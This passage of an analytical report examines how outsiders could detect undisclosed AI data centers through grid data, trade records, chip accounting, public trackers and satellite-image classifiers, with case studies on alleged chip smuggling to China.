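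Oil fields offer similar cover, because many burn off gas they can't sell, and a data center could generate electricity from it, as Bitcoin miners already do. Satellites can measure the flares, so a flare that shrinks while oil production continues shows that somebody has found a use for the gas. The new use could equally be a pipeline or an ordinary power plant, so an analyst would still need to look for buildings and cooling equipment nearby.

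### Where the data are missing

The United States and most European countries publish hourly electricity demand for the whole country or large regions. China publishes monthly national totals but no comparable hourly series for small areas. Turkmenistan and Eritrea publish very little, and outsiders have to estimate even North Korea's annual generation. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitoring electricity use requires the cooperation of utilities, which a government hiding a data center would prevent. Wasil and colleagues suggest that other governments could obtain grid data through espionage or place their own measuring devices on the grid.

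Satellite images of power equipment can replace some of this information. Transmission lines give a rough upper limit on supply, since a single 220-kilovolt line can typically carry a few hundred megawatts. But satellites can't measure the current in a line, so images can't show how much power a site is using or whether its load is steady.

A sensor plugged into an ordinary wall outlet can measure the frequency of the grid, which falls slightly when load increases and rises when it drops. Generators commonly have settings that give approximately this response:

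Change in frequency = 5% × normal frequency × (change in load ÷ total generation)

On a grid of 300,000 MW, about the size of the one serving the eastern United States, a sudden 100 MW change would shift the frequency by only 0.001 hertz. Normal fluctuations are at least ten times as large. On an isolated grid the size of Iceland's, the shift would be about 0.11 hertz, which should stand out. Repeated swings in power demand from AI training might also be detectable there, unless the operator smoothed them.

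Much larger changes in load can matter even on a big grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* describes how about 1,500 MW of data-center load in Northern Virginia disconnected within seconds in July 2024. But a site that increases its load gradually causes no clear change in frequency, and a single sensor can't locate the source of a change. The method also works poorly in a small country whose grid is linked to a large one, as Mongolia's main grid is to Russia's, because generators across the whole system absorb the change.

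## What do trade records and chip counts reveal?

Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and most chips cross at least one border on the way to a data center, so governments and manufacturers have records of them. These records can show that somebody has acquired a large amount of computing capacity, even in a country that publishes no electricity data, but they rarely identify a particular building.

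### Customs records

Exporters and importers declare each shipment under a product code, and nearly all countries use the same first six digits. Most servers come under 8471.50, many graphics cards under 8471.80, and bare processors under 8542.31. These codes are too broad to identify AI hardware, since an AI server can have the same code as one that hosts a shop's website.

The declared value and weight can help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg and costs $200,000 to $300,000, or roughly $2,000 per kilogram. An ordinary server might weigh 25 kg and cost $10,000, or $400 per kilogram. If the average value per kilogram of a country's server imports rises several-fold, the country is probably importing AI servers. A smuggler can defeat this test by declaring a false value or product.

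A large purchase is easier to notice in a small economy. Epoch AI assumes that servers and networking cost $26 billion per GW, so equipping a site with 100 MW of IT power would cost about $2.6 billion. Mongolia imports roughly $12 billion of goods a year, so the purchase would be obvious in its trade statistics if the importer declared it. The same purchase could look like ordinary trade in Malaysia, which trades electronics on a huge scale.

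Data companies sell individual customs declarations from some countries, including India and Vietnam. A declaration may name the seller, the buyer and the server model. The United States releases similar records only for cargo that arrives by sea, but AI servers usually travel by air. Importers can also ask customs officials to withhold their names.

Analysts can also compare both countries' records of the same trade, a method called mirror statistics:

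Gap = exports that country A reports sending to B − imports that B reports receiving from A

Suppose country A reports $2 billion of server exports to country B, but B reports only $1.2 billion of server imports from A. The missing $800 million worth of servers may have gone to a third country, or may still be in transit or in a free-trade zone that B leaves out of its statistics. B's customs office may also have classified them under a different code. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't, so the figures rarely match exactly even when both countries report accurately.

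Re-export hubs such as Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai make trade records still harder to interpret, because traders there buy goods and resell them abroad. Company accounts can also obscure where chips go, as when Nvidia bills many customers in Singapore but ships very few chips there. If smugglers take servers out of a hub without declaring them, mirror statistics show no gap, because the exporting country and the hub both recorded the original shipment correctly. An investigator then has to check whether the servers are still in the hub.

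### Servers that went missing

Bloomberg reported on such a check at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 missing.

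Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia GPU. If the rest were H100s, running all the missing chips would take about 98 MW of IT power, so they alone could fill a 100 MW site. But the gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China. Some could have been in warehouses or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that nobody diverted any of them.

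In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors presented more direct evidence, alleging that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. They state explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. For the rest, they argue that the buyer couldn't have stored or used so many servers and that brokers diverted most of them to China. As of April 2026, courts had not ruled on most of the smuggling allegations Epoch AI had collected.

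The Supermicro case also shows that such a scheme can stay out of public view for a long time. The US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company well before the indictment made the allegations public.

Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes how the Financial Times used sales contracts, company documents and insiders to trace $1 billion of restricted chips sold in China over three months in 2025. Some of these chips may have come through the Supermicro scheme, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

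Sellers' checks don't always stop a diversion. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI still counts the order as a likely diversion.

### Plans for data centers in China

Tenders and building approvals can reveal where companies plan to install chips. In 2025, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to uncover plans for data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring desert regions. According to Quartz, Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about three dozen sites, although the US government had not granted the licenses needed to buy them.

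The documents showed what the companies wanted to install, but not that they had obtained the chips. The companies could have been counting on smugglers or a change in US policy, or exaggerating to attract investment. Still, the documents revealed projects that would have been hard to find in images. An even split would put about 3,200 chips at each site, which would use only about 5 MW, though some sites were probably much larger.

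Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) reports a wider search of public documents that found many more sites. Strider, an intelligence company, searched for projects that Chinese sources describe as "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers" and identified 207 that belonged to Chinese organizations. Of these, 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. An analyst at a consultancy linked to the Chinese government had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024, so Strider either missed some or used a narrower definition.

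Strider's search worked because Chinese companies and local governments publicize these projects. A government that wanted to hide a site could avoid the usual terms and award the contracts without a public tender.

### Adding up the world's chips

Chip accounting starts from the total supply instead of individual shipments:

Untraced computing capacity = capacity produced − capacity held by known owners

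Epoch AI estimates production mainly from chip designers' revenue and average prices. It puts Nvidia's data-center computing revenue at $111 billion for February to October 2025. That would equal 3.7 million chips at $30,000 each, but only 2.8 million at $40,000. Epoch AI uses more detailed information on prices and chip models, so its error should be smaller than this gap, but a modest mistake about prices can still shift its estimate by hundreds of thousands of chips.

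Epoch AI divides the chips among owners using analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue, and checks some of these estimates against the company's capital spending. It can also compare the result with a known site. By its estimate, Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, and about 250,000 were at Abilene by September. This is plausible because Abilene was Oracle's largest project.

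Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They call the units "chips," but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. The following breakdown is for the end of 2025, the latest date in Epoch AI's ownership data.

| Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million |
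| CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Chinese customers, through official channels | 1.12 million |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

Google alone had about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "everyone else" row are a first upper limit on the capacity that unknown owners could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these too. They judge, without having counted, that about a million would remain unaccounted for, which would limit the size of the largest hidden site.

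Small corrections to the large totals can greatly change the remainder. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the organization found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten's final figure for unaccounted chips.

### Why an untraced chip may not be hidden

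Most owners in the last category aren't secret. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, projects supported by national governments, businesses that run their own AI models, and research labs. Tesla, for example, disclosed about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Nobody has added up all these smaller holdings, partly because many of the companies don't publish them.

Other chips haven't been installed yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server manufacturer, and the chips can take weeks or months to start running in a data center. Even a company that buys openly may have chips in storage. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 79,000 GPUs waiting for power at the end of 2025.

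The upper limit also omits some chips. Epoch AI's total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but ChinaTalk estimates that nine other Chinese companies had sold about 204,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's ownership data also don't show which country a chip is in, let alone which building, so a known owner can still have a hidden site.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The smuggled chips should be within the 3.36 million, because Epoch AI assumes that the largest companies didn't divert theirs and doesn't include smuggled chips in its official Chinese total. One way to estimate their number starts from the known cases:

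Smuggled chips = known diversions that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90%. If 150,000 of them reached China and 25% of all smuggling is detected, the true total is 600,000. At a detection rate of 10% the total would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be about 190,000. Epoch AI considers all three rates possible. Its median of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be good guides to chip smuggling.

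The other method starts from sales inside China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips. Epoch AI takes a broader approach, multiplying the estimated number of sellers by their annual sales and adding an allowance for buyers who don't go through these sellers.

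Combining both methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is similar, but both rely partly on earlier work by CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

ChinaTalk also made a full account for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

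| Source of computing capacity | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The legal imports are the most certain because ChinaTalk could take them from public companies' accounts. The smuggling estimate is much less stable. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models need, also came to roughly 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is within a factor of ten.

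### Transformers, turbines and other equipment

A data center also needs heavy equipment that is harder to smuggle than chips. The table shows roughly what a site with 100 MW of IT power (130 MW of facility power) would have to buy.

| Equipment | Quantity | Customs code | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Two or three of about 100 megavolt-amperes | 8504.23 | Utilities, mines, factories |
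| Gas turbines, if the site makes its own power | Eight of the size at xAI's Memphis site | 8411.82 | Power companies, oil and gas fields |
| Chillers | About 30 of the largest air-cooled type | 8418.69 | Airports, hospitals, factories |
| Diesel generators | Dozens, for full backup | 8502.13 | Hospitals, mines, telecom companies |
| Fiber-optic cable | Depends on the distance to the network | 8544.70 | Telecom companies, railways |

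Transformers of this size can weigh around 100 tons and often take two years or more to arrive, so an order could provide early warning. But each of these purchases has an ordinary explanation. An analyst would learn more from a buyer who ordered several of them for the same remote place, especially one with no mine or factory. Quantity is least informative for fiber, because one cable can serve a very large site, but a new route to an empty area might be worth investigating.

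So far, analysts have mostly used such equipment to measure or date sites they already knew about, as they did with the turbines and substations at Memphis and Abilene. There is little public evidence that purchases of transformers, chillers or fiber have led anyone to an unknown AI data center. China makes all of this equipment itself, so a Chinese project might leave no customs record.

### Tracking chips instead of looking for buildings

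Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments checking compliance with an AI agreement should concentrate on chips rather than buildings. Their main reason is that AI developers can increasingly divide one training run among several sites. A government could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW. Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily hide sites that small and would accept a 30% higher cost to do so.

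They also point out that most data centers don't do AI work, and some run classified government networks, so inspecting every large one would be intrusive and wasteful. Chips are easier to control at the source, since fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

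Under such a system, inspectors would register each chip at the factory and track it to an approved data center. They would then count the chips there and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Future chips could also prove their location remotely by responding to signals from servers in known places. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km from the server. The chip would sign its response with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

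A registry of new chips wouldn't cover the existing ones. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 100,000 is only 0.5% of that. Governments would have to declare the chips they already had, and others would have to search for undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with perfect tracking of new chips, one search at the start of the agreement would be enough. In practice, searches would have to continue because smugglers could still take chips in transit or from approved sites.

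Chips from untracked factories are another problem. ChinaTalk estimates that China has already produced about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could monitor China's factories only with its government's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, because it would be too large and complex. A secret factory would be easier to build if older, simpler chips were enough for dangerous AI, but it would still be easier to find than the data centers using its chips.

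Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend monitoring both chips and data-center construction, though they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. An inventory can show that 50,000 chips are missing, as at Megaspeed, but inspectors would still need images, power records or an informant to find the building that holds them.

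## How complete are the public trackers of large AI data centers?

Epoch AI estimates that its free data-center hub, the source of many of the figures above, covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity. Most of the missing 55% probably isn't secret, because the hub leaves out many small and older sites. But company announcements, permits or news reports had usually revealed the listed sites before Epoch AI examined them, so the hub is a poor guide to how easily outsiders would find a site whose owner kept it quiet.

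### What Epoch AI's hub contains

The newest version lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, according to Epoch AI. Most are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The rest are in at least six other countries: Australia, China, Malaysia, Norway, Portugal and the UAE. The five largest sites are all American and have 28% of the total IT power.

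Epoch AI selects sites mainly by computing capacity, but accepts smaller ones outside the United States to make the list more balanced. It sets no fixed minimum size, and one entry covers about 17 MW that xAI uses in a shared building in Atlanta. With some exceptions, a site must have started operating in 2024 or later. A planned site qualifies only if construction has begun and Epoch AI thinks it has a significant chance of being finished.

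This rule keeps out many speculative projects, but it also makes future growth look too slow. Globaia (2026), which charts the hub's data, shows the listed sites' IT power rising only from 35.6 GW to 35.7 GW during 2029. Builders have not yet broken ground on most of the sites that will open that year.

The hub lists sites' addresses more often than the companies using their chips. When it covered 96 sites, Epoch AI gave a street address for 82, the owner of the chips for 86, and the companies using the chips for 71. It labels each owner and user as confident, likely or speculative. For example, it labels OpenAI a speculative user of the chips that the cloud company CoreWeave owns at a site in Dalton, Georgia. The 96 sites had 576 dated entries on construction and capacity, an average of six per site.

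Epoch AI has no fixed update schedule and adds sites as it verifies them. Some entries go a long time without a new image. In Globaia's September 2026 copy of the data, the latest image described for Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, northern China, was from December 2025.

Other entries change quickly. Between the 96-site and 99-site versions, Colossus 2 went from 946 to 1,246 MW of IT power and overtook New Carlisle as the largest site. Meta's Prometheus gained at least 200 MW, reaching 676 MW. These two revisions, rather than the three added sites, account for most of the 600 MW increase in the hub's total.

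Epoch AI usually learns about a site from text, then looks at images. Its sources include company announcements, news, social media posts, other databases and its own older list of more than 500 GPU clusters, which relies mainly on public disclosures and media reports. The New York Times alerted it to the Amazon sites in Mississippi, and the data company Aterio had reported the Goodnight data center in Texas. If Epoch AI can't find a reported site in published images, it uses AI tools to look for a more precise address in permits and other documents.

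### How much of the world's AI computing is in the hub?

Published accounts disagree about whether the hub covers 15% of AI computing or misses 15%. The figure dates from November 2025, when the hub opened with 13 American sites. Epoch AI estimated that those sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, which it rounded to 15%.

When 404 Media reported on Epoch AI's map, the sites on it held an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, which left about 85% off the map. 404 Media quoted Epoch AI's explanation that "this subset is an estimated 15% of AI compute." TechSpot drew on the same material but reversed the meaning by putting the figure directly after a remark about sites too obscure to find and calling them "this hidden subset."

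Koopmanschap and Barten correctly describe the 15% as the share inside the hub, but the figure was eight months old when they published it in July 2026. They also apply it to a later world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and 2.5 million is only about 12% of that.

The current estimate is much higher. Epoch AI reported 44% coverage across 86 sites in mid-September 2026, and 45% on November 6, with a 90% range of 30 to 78%. Epoch has to keep adding capacity to the hub to maintain its share, because the world's stock of chips is growing.

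At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW, the hub's 15 GW of IT power supports about 15 million. If that is 45% of the world total, the total is about 33 million, and 18 million are outside the hub. Using the 90% range for that share, the number outside could be from about 4 million to 35 million. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be far too small to notice in a remainder this uncertain.

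Coverage is probably much better for the largest sites. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI says it believes its data include most of the sites that have held or will hold the record for computing capacity from 2024 through 2028. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing and that together they could have significant computing capacity. About 360 more sites of 50 MW each would account for the missing 18 million H100-equivalents.

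The hub can also add sites after they have started running. In Globaia's September 2026 copy, the listed sites have about 5.8 million H100-equivalents in November 2025, more than twice what Epoch AI counted at the time. Part of the difference comes from how Globaia fills gaps between dated observations, which can show capacity before a building opened. But much of the capacity now in the hub was already running in November 2025 at sites Epoch AI hadn't yet listed.

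### How the other trackers compare

The Federation of American Scientists mentions three broader lists: Data Center Map, Baxtel and the Open Source Data Center Atlas from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. All three use permits, news articles and other open sources, and the federation warns that their completeness and accuracy vary. The table compares them with other trackers.

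| Tracker | Main sources | What it offers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hub | Images, permits, company statements | Power, computing capacity and history of 99 AI sites | Free |
| SemiAnalysis | Satellite images and other research | A model of data-center capacity | Sold |
| Cleanview | Permits, utility filings, satellite images | Power and construction status, building by building | Sold |
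| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Data Center Map, Baxtel | Permits, news and other open sources | Locations of data centers | Varies |
| OpenStreetMap | Volunteers | About 1,300 US facilities tagged as data centers, of every type | Free |

OpenStreetMap lists more than ten times as many sites as Epoch AI, but that doesn't necessarily make it better for finding AI data centers, because it doesn't distinguish a campus full of AI chips from a small building that hosts websites. It could still help an analyst check which known data centers are adding cooling equipment.

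The data in Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) are free, so outsiders can check individual entries and suggest additions, which is harder with the private trackers. But other projects can also reuse the data, so two trackers may agree because they share a source. All of Globaia's figures come from Epoch AI. The tracker computecompute.org starts from Epoch AI's list and adds information from Wikidata and permit registries, according to Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources*.

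Comparisons between trackers are more useful when each does its own research. In January 2026, for example, SemiAnalysis's figure of 400 MW for Colossus 2 was close to the 350 MW of cooling visible in satellite images.

An industry listing probably gave an opening date months too early for the first 50 MW building at the Nebius data center in Vineland, New Jersey. SynMax found the building still cold in March 2026, months after the listed date. That finding is consistent with Epoch AI's records, as copied by Globaia, which list 22,500 Nvidia B300 chips at the site as of April 15. At the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for B300s in Dalton, those chips would use about 49 MW, roughly the capacity of one building.

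Some apparent disagreements come from different definitions. In November 2025, when the hub listed facility power, 404 Media reported that Prometheus used 691 MW. The newest version of the hub lists 676 MW of IT power, which looks slightly smaller but would be at least 800 MW of facility power. Trackers may also draw a site's boundary differently. Epoch AI's entry for Prometheus includes space in data centers that Meta shares with other companies. Cleanview's description of the project distinguishes the older buildings on Meta's campus, the newer AI buildings and the tents.

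### When trackers corrected the public record

In April 2026, Cleanview investigated Project Matador, a large data-center campus that Fermi America is developing in Texas. Fermi stated on its website that the first stage of construction was complete, but Cleanview saw no above-ground construction of the data-center buildings in satellite images. It then compared images from successive months and saw no progress. Axios and The Washington Post covered the finding.

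Fermi may have meant that it had finished preparing the land, much as Khazna may have used "steel structures" in an unusual sense. But a reader of the website could easily have thought that the data halls were well under way. The images were enough to correct that impression because they only had to show whether any buildings were going up, which is much easier to determine than how much power the buildings will use.

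In another well-known finding, Cleanview in 2026 identified Amazon as the company planning a 7.65 GW gas power plant in West Texas to supply a data-center campus. The New York Times ran the story the next day, and Amazon issued a statement the following Monday that, by Cleanview's account, confirmed everything Cleanview had published. The plant's capacity is more than a third of the combined facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's hub.

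Cleanview says it took only a few hours to identify the project and link it to Amazon, but that the work depended on a database it had spent two and a half years building. It uses this story to promote a product, so it may understate the time. The finding itself is much better supported, because Amazon confirmed it.

The company that owns the Dalton buildings expected the site CoreWeave uses there to be operational in the first half of 2025. A satellite image from late August still showed no cooling units or backup generators, and Epoch AI dates the start of operation to February 2026.

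### Why finding announced sites is easier

Globaia's copy of the hub shows how much Epoch AI depends on disclosures. For xAI's 17 MW of capacity in Atlanta, the evidence includes a local authority's approval of a $700 million investment and a Business Insider report on the number of chips. xAI shares the building with other tenants, so Epoch AI couldn't have determined xAI's share by counting cooling fans.

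Epoch AI's entry for a site near Melbourne also relies on a disclosure. The roof had 53 chillers in May 2026, more than enough for the 18,400 Nvidia GPUs that the owner, Firmus, had announced. Epoch AI lists only the announced chips to avoid guessing what else might be there. For a CoreWeave site in Norway, it took the 42 MW capacity and the start of construction from the developer's announcements. Satellite images confirmed that the building was finished, but Epoch AI didn't need them to discover the project.

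This is a sensible way to build an accurate database, but it creates a discovery bias. The hub's overall coverage combines two very different success rates:

Coverage = (share of capacity at disclosed sites × success rate for disclosed sites) + (share at undisclosed sites × success rate for undisclosed sites)

Suppose undisclosed sites have 2% of the world's capacity and Epoch AI covers half of the rest. Its total coverage would be 49% if it found none of the undisclosed sites and 51% if it found all of them. Both figures are well within the current coverage estimate of 30 to 78%, so that estimate can't show whether Epoch AI is good at finding undisclosed sites.

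Comparing two lists doesn't solve the problem either. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both samples. The same formula for data centers would be:

Estimated number of sites = (sites on list A × sites on list B) ÷ sites on both lists

If one tracker had 100 sites, another had 80, and 60 were on both, the estimated total would be 133 sites. But this assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. Trackers that use the same press releases will have a large overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If one list started as a copy of the other and then added sites, the estimate would equal the number of sites on the longer list, as if none were missing. A secret site with no announcement or permit would be unlikely to appear on either list.

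The trackers are also biased toward larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less attention, so they leave fewer traces. Permits are less helpful abroad, because Epoch AI can't always find them online.

The trackers' published accounts don't include a clear case of outsiders finding a large, unannounced AI data center by searching images of an area they had no reason to suspect. Epoch AI came closest when it happened upon Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, but it was already searching a business park known for data centers. Cleanview's discovery in West Texas is impressive because the power plant was still only planned, so Cleanview had no finished building to recognize and had to connect the project to Amazon by other means.

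These examples don't prove that a search without a tip-off would fail. Trackers have little reason to photograph empty regions when announcements and permits already give them more sites than they can measure. Their record is therefore better evidence of how they choose to search than of what images could reveal.

### China, the Gulf and Africa

The hub's coverage of China is thin. Three of its 86 sites in September 2026 were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, while Strider had identified 106 operating Chinese AI and supercomputing centers by 2025. The hub lists a total of about 113,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger campus and Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, about 6% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates were in China, excluding chips rented abroad. Adding a few more sites of this size would still leave coverage of China far below the global figure of 45%.

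Epoch AI studied the two Chinese sites in different ways. At Horinger, it combined images with public information, including an official ceremony in October 2023 and a local government notice about the completion of Building 2. At Zhangbei, it relied more on images. Alibaba began installing new chillers on existing buildings there in July 2024. In December 2025, snow in the fan openings of some chillers suggested that they weren't running, since warm air would have melted it.

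Zhangbei also shows that looking only for new buildings isn't enough. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China already had 633 large and very large data centers of all kinds in 2023. An owner could put AI chips in one of them without clearing any land. New chillers might be the only visible sign, and someone would have to compare sharp images from different dates to notice them.

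Companies in the Gulf have widely publicized their largest projects. Epoch AI's hub has an entry for OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Federation of American Scientists followed Khazna's construction in Ajman. Both projects were publicly known, so this work confirmed and measured known sites. It suggests that outsiders can follow such sites in the Gulf reasonably well, even if they sometimes lack recent sharp images.

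Even less information is available on Africa. In August 2026, Epoch AI described the hub as covering North America, Europe and Asia, without mentioning Africa or South America. One likely reason is that these two continents have almost no computing hubs, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. The report also says that more than 150 countries have none at all.

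But if this count relies on disclosed sites, it has the same weakness as the trackers. The hub lists no sites in Africa, which fits the known distribution of AI data centers but would also be expected if a government had secretly built one there.

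## Could a systematic search of images find a data center nobody has reported?

Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centers will be so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them. Searching images of a whole region may be the only way to find such a site from public material. This could probably work for a new site of 100 MW or more on open land, but the published evidence is thin. The main difficulty is false alarms, because even a classifier that never misses a data center can also flag thousands of hospitals, factories and warehouses.

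### How a wide-area search works

The searcher chooses a region and collects images covering all of it. Software picks out the large buildings, or only those that have appeared since an earlier image. A classifier, a program trained on labeled examples, then scores each building on how much it resembles a data center. A person examines the highest-scoring buildings in sharper images and looks for other evidence, such as a permit.

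The searcher has to choose the score above which a person checks a building. A lower cutoff catches more data centers but also gives that person more ordinary buildings to check.

Cost largely determines which images to use at each step. Sentinel-2 images are free, and one good workstation can easily process the 10 billion pixels that cover a country of a million square kilometers. At 50 cm resolution, covering the same country would take 400 times as many pixels, and new images would cost about $12 million. It therefore makes sense to start with the free images and buy sharper ones only for the best candidates. Archive images have a minimum order of $40, so images of 1,000 candidates would cost $40,000.

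The free images don't show cooling fans or generators, so the first step can select buildings only by their size, shape, surroundings and date of construction, and most large buildings have to pass it. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, which is 20 pixels in these images and the size of a supermarket.

Epoch AI did a small version of this search when it looked by eye for Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, which covers about 1,900 square kilometers. A country of a million square kilometers is about 500 times as large. A search without a tip-off would also have to allow for every company's design, not just Amazon's.

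### Joshua Clymer's classifier

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings as data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They don't say how many large sites the sample contained, what images Clymer used or how often the program flagged ordinary buildings.

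The number of large sites matters because a mediocre classifier can get a perfect score on a small sample. If it finds all *n* sites in a random sample, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is:

Highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Large sites in the sample, all found | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

The four misses are equally weak evidence, because a classifier that caught half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range the classifier begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

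The missing false-alarm rate is a bigger problem for anyone planning a search. A program that flagged every building above a certain size could also have caught all the large sites and missed the four small ones. Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires testing the program on many ordinary buildings. If it produced no false alarms on 300 of them, the rate could still be 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 buildings with none.

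### Detectors for other kinds of site

An earlier master's thesis, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016), attempted the same task with much coarser images. It tested two ways of describing the patterns of light and dark around a point in an image. The test set came from 79 scenes taken by Landsat 8, whose ordinary color images have 30 m pixels. A 2,000-square-meter building covers only about two pixels at that resolution, so the program had to rely mainly on large roofs and their surroundings. Buskirk also used the test data to choose the program's settings, which tends to overstate how well a classifier would perform on new images.

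Later classifiers have used sharper images and modern neural networks. In *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning*, Pritt and Chern (2020) sorted objects and facilities into 63 classes, using both the image and data about how the satellite took it. Their system ran on a single server with one graphics card. But sorting facilities that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding them in a large area. *CI-dataset and DetDSCI methodology* (2021) addresses detecting airports and electrical substations, which differ greatly in size. A substation detector could also help find data centers, although most substations serve something else.

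The best evidence that a worldwide search is practical comes from renewable energy. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped commercial solar plants and onshore wind turbines around the world and dated their construction as far back as October 2017. It used locations from OpenStreetMap as training examples and a second model to filter out false alarms, but notes that this filtering still takes "non-trivial labor investments."

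Data centers are harder to detect than solar plants. Rows of solar panels look much the same in Spain as in India, while a data hall can look like a warehouse, and its cooling equipment varies from one company to another. There are also fewer examples for training a classifier. OpenStreetMap has only about 1,300 US data centers of all kinds. Locations taken from addresses or permits can also be imprecise, because they may mark the entrance road instead of the building. A classifier trained on well-known American sites could do much worse in a country with different designs, which is where a searcher might need it most.

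### Why smaller sites blend in

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the 10 MW threshold by comparing a data center's cooling equipment with what is common on ordinary US commercial buildings.

| Power | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of the rest |
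| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space, have central chillers |
| 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers serving a 12-meter container | 43% of buildings, with 58% of all floor space, have similar packaged air conditioning |

A 10 MW data center would stand out because it has a row of cooling towers next to a building only the size of a supermarket. Cooling towers of this kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so they usually serve buildings much larger than 2,000 square meters.

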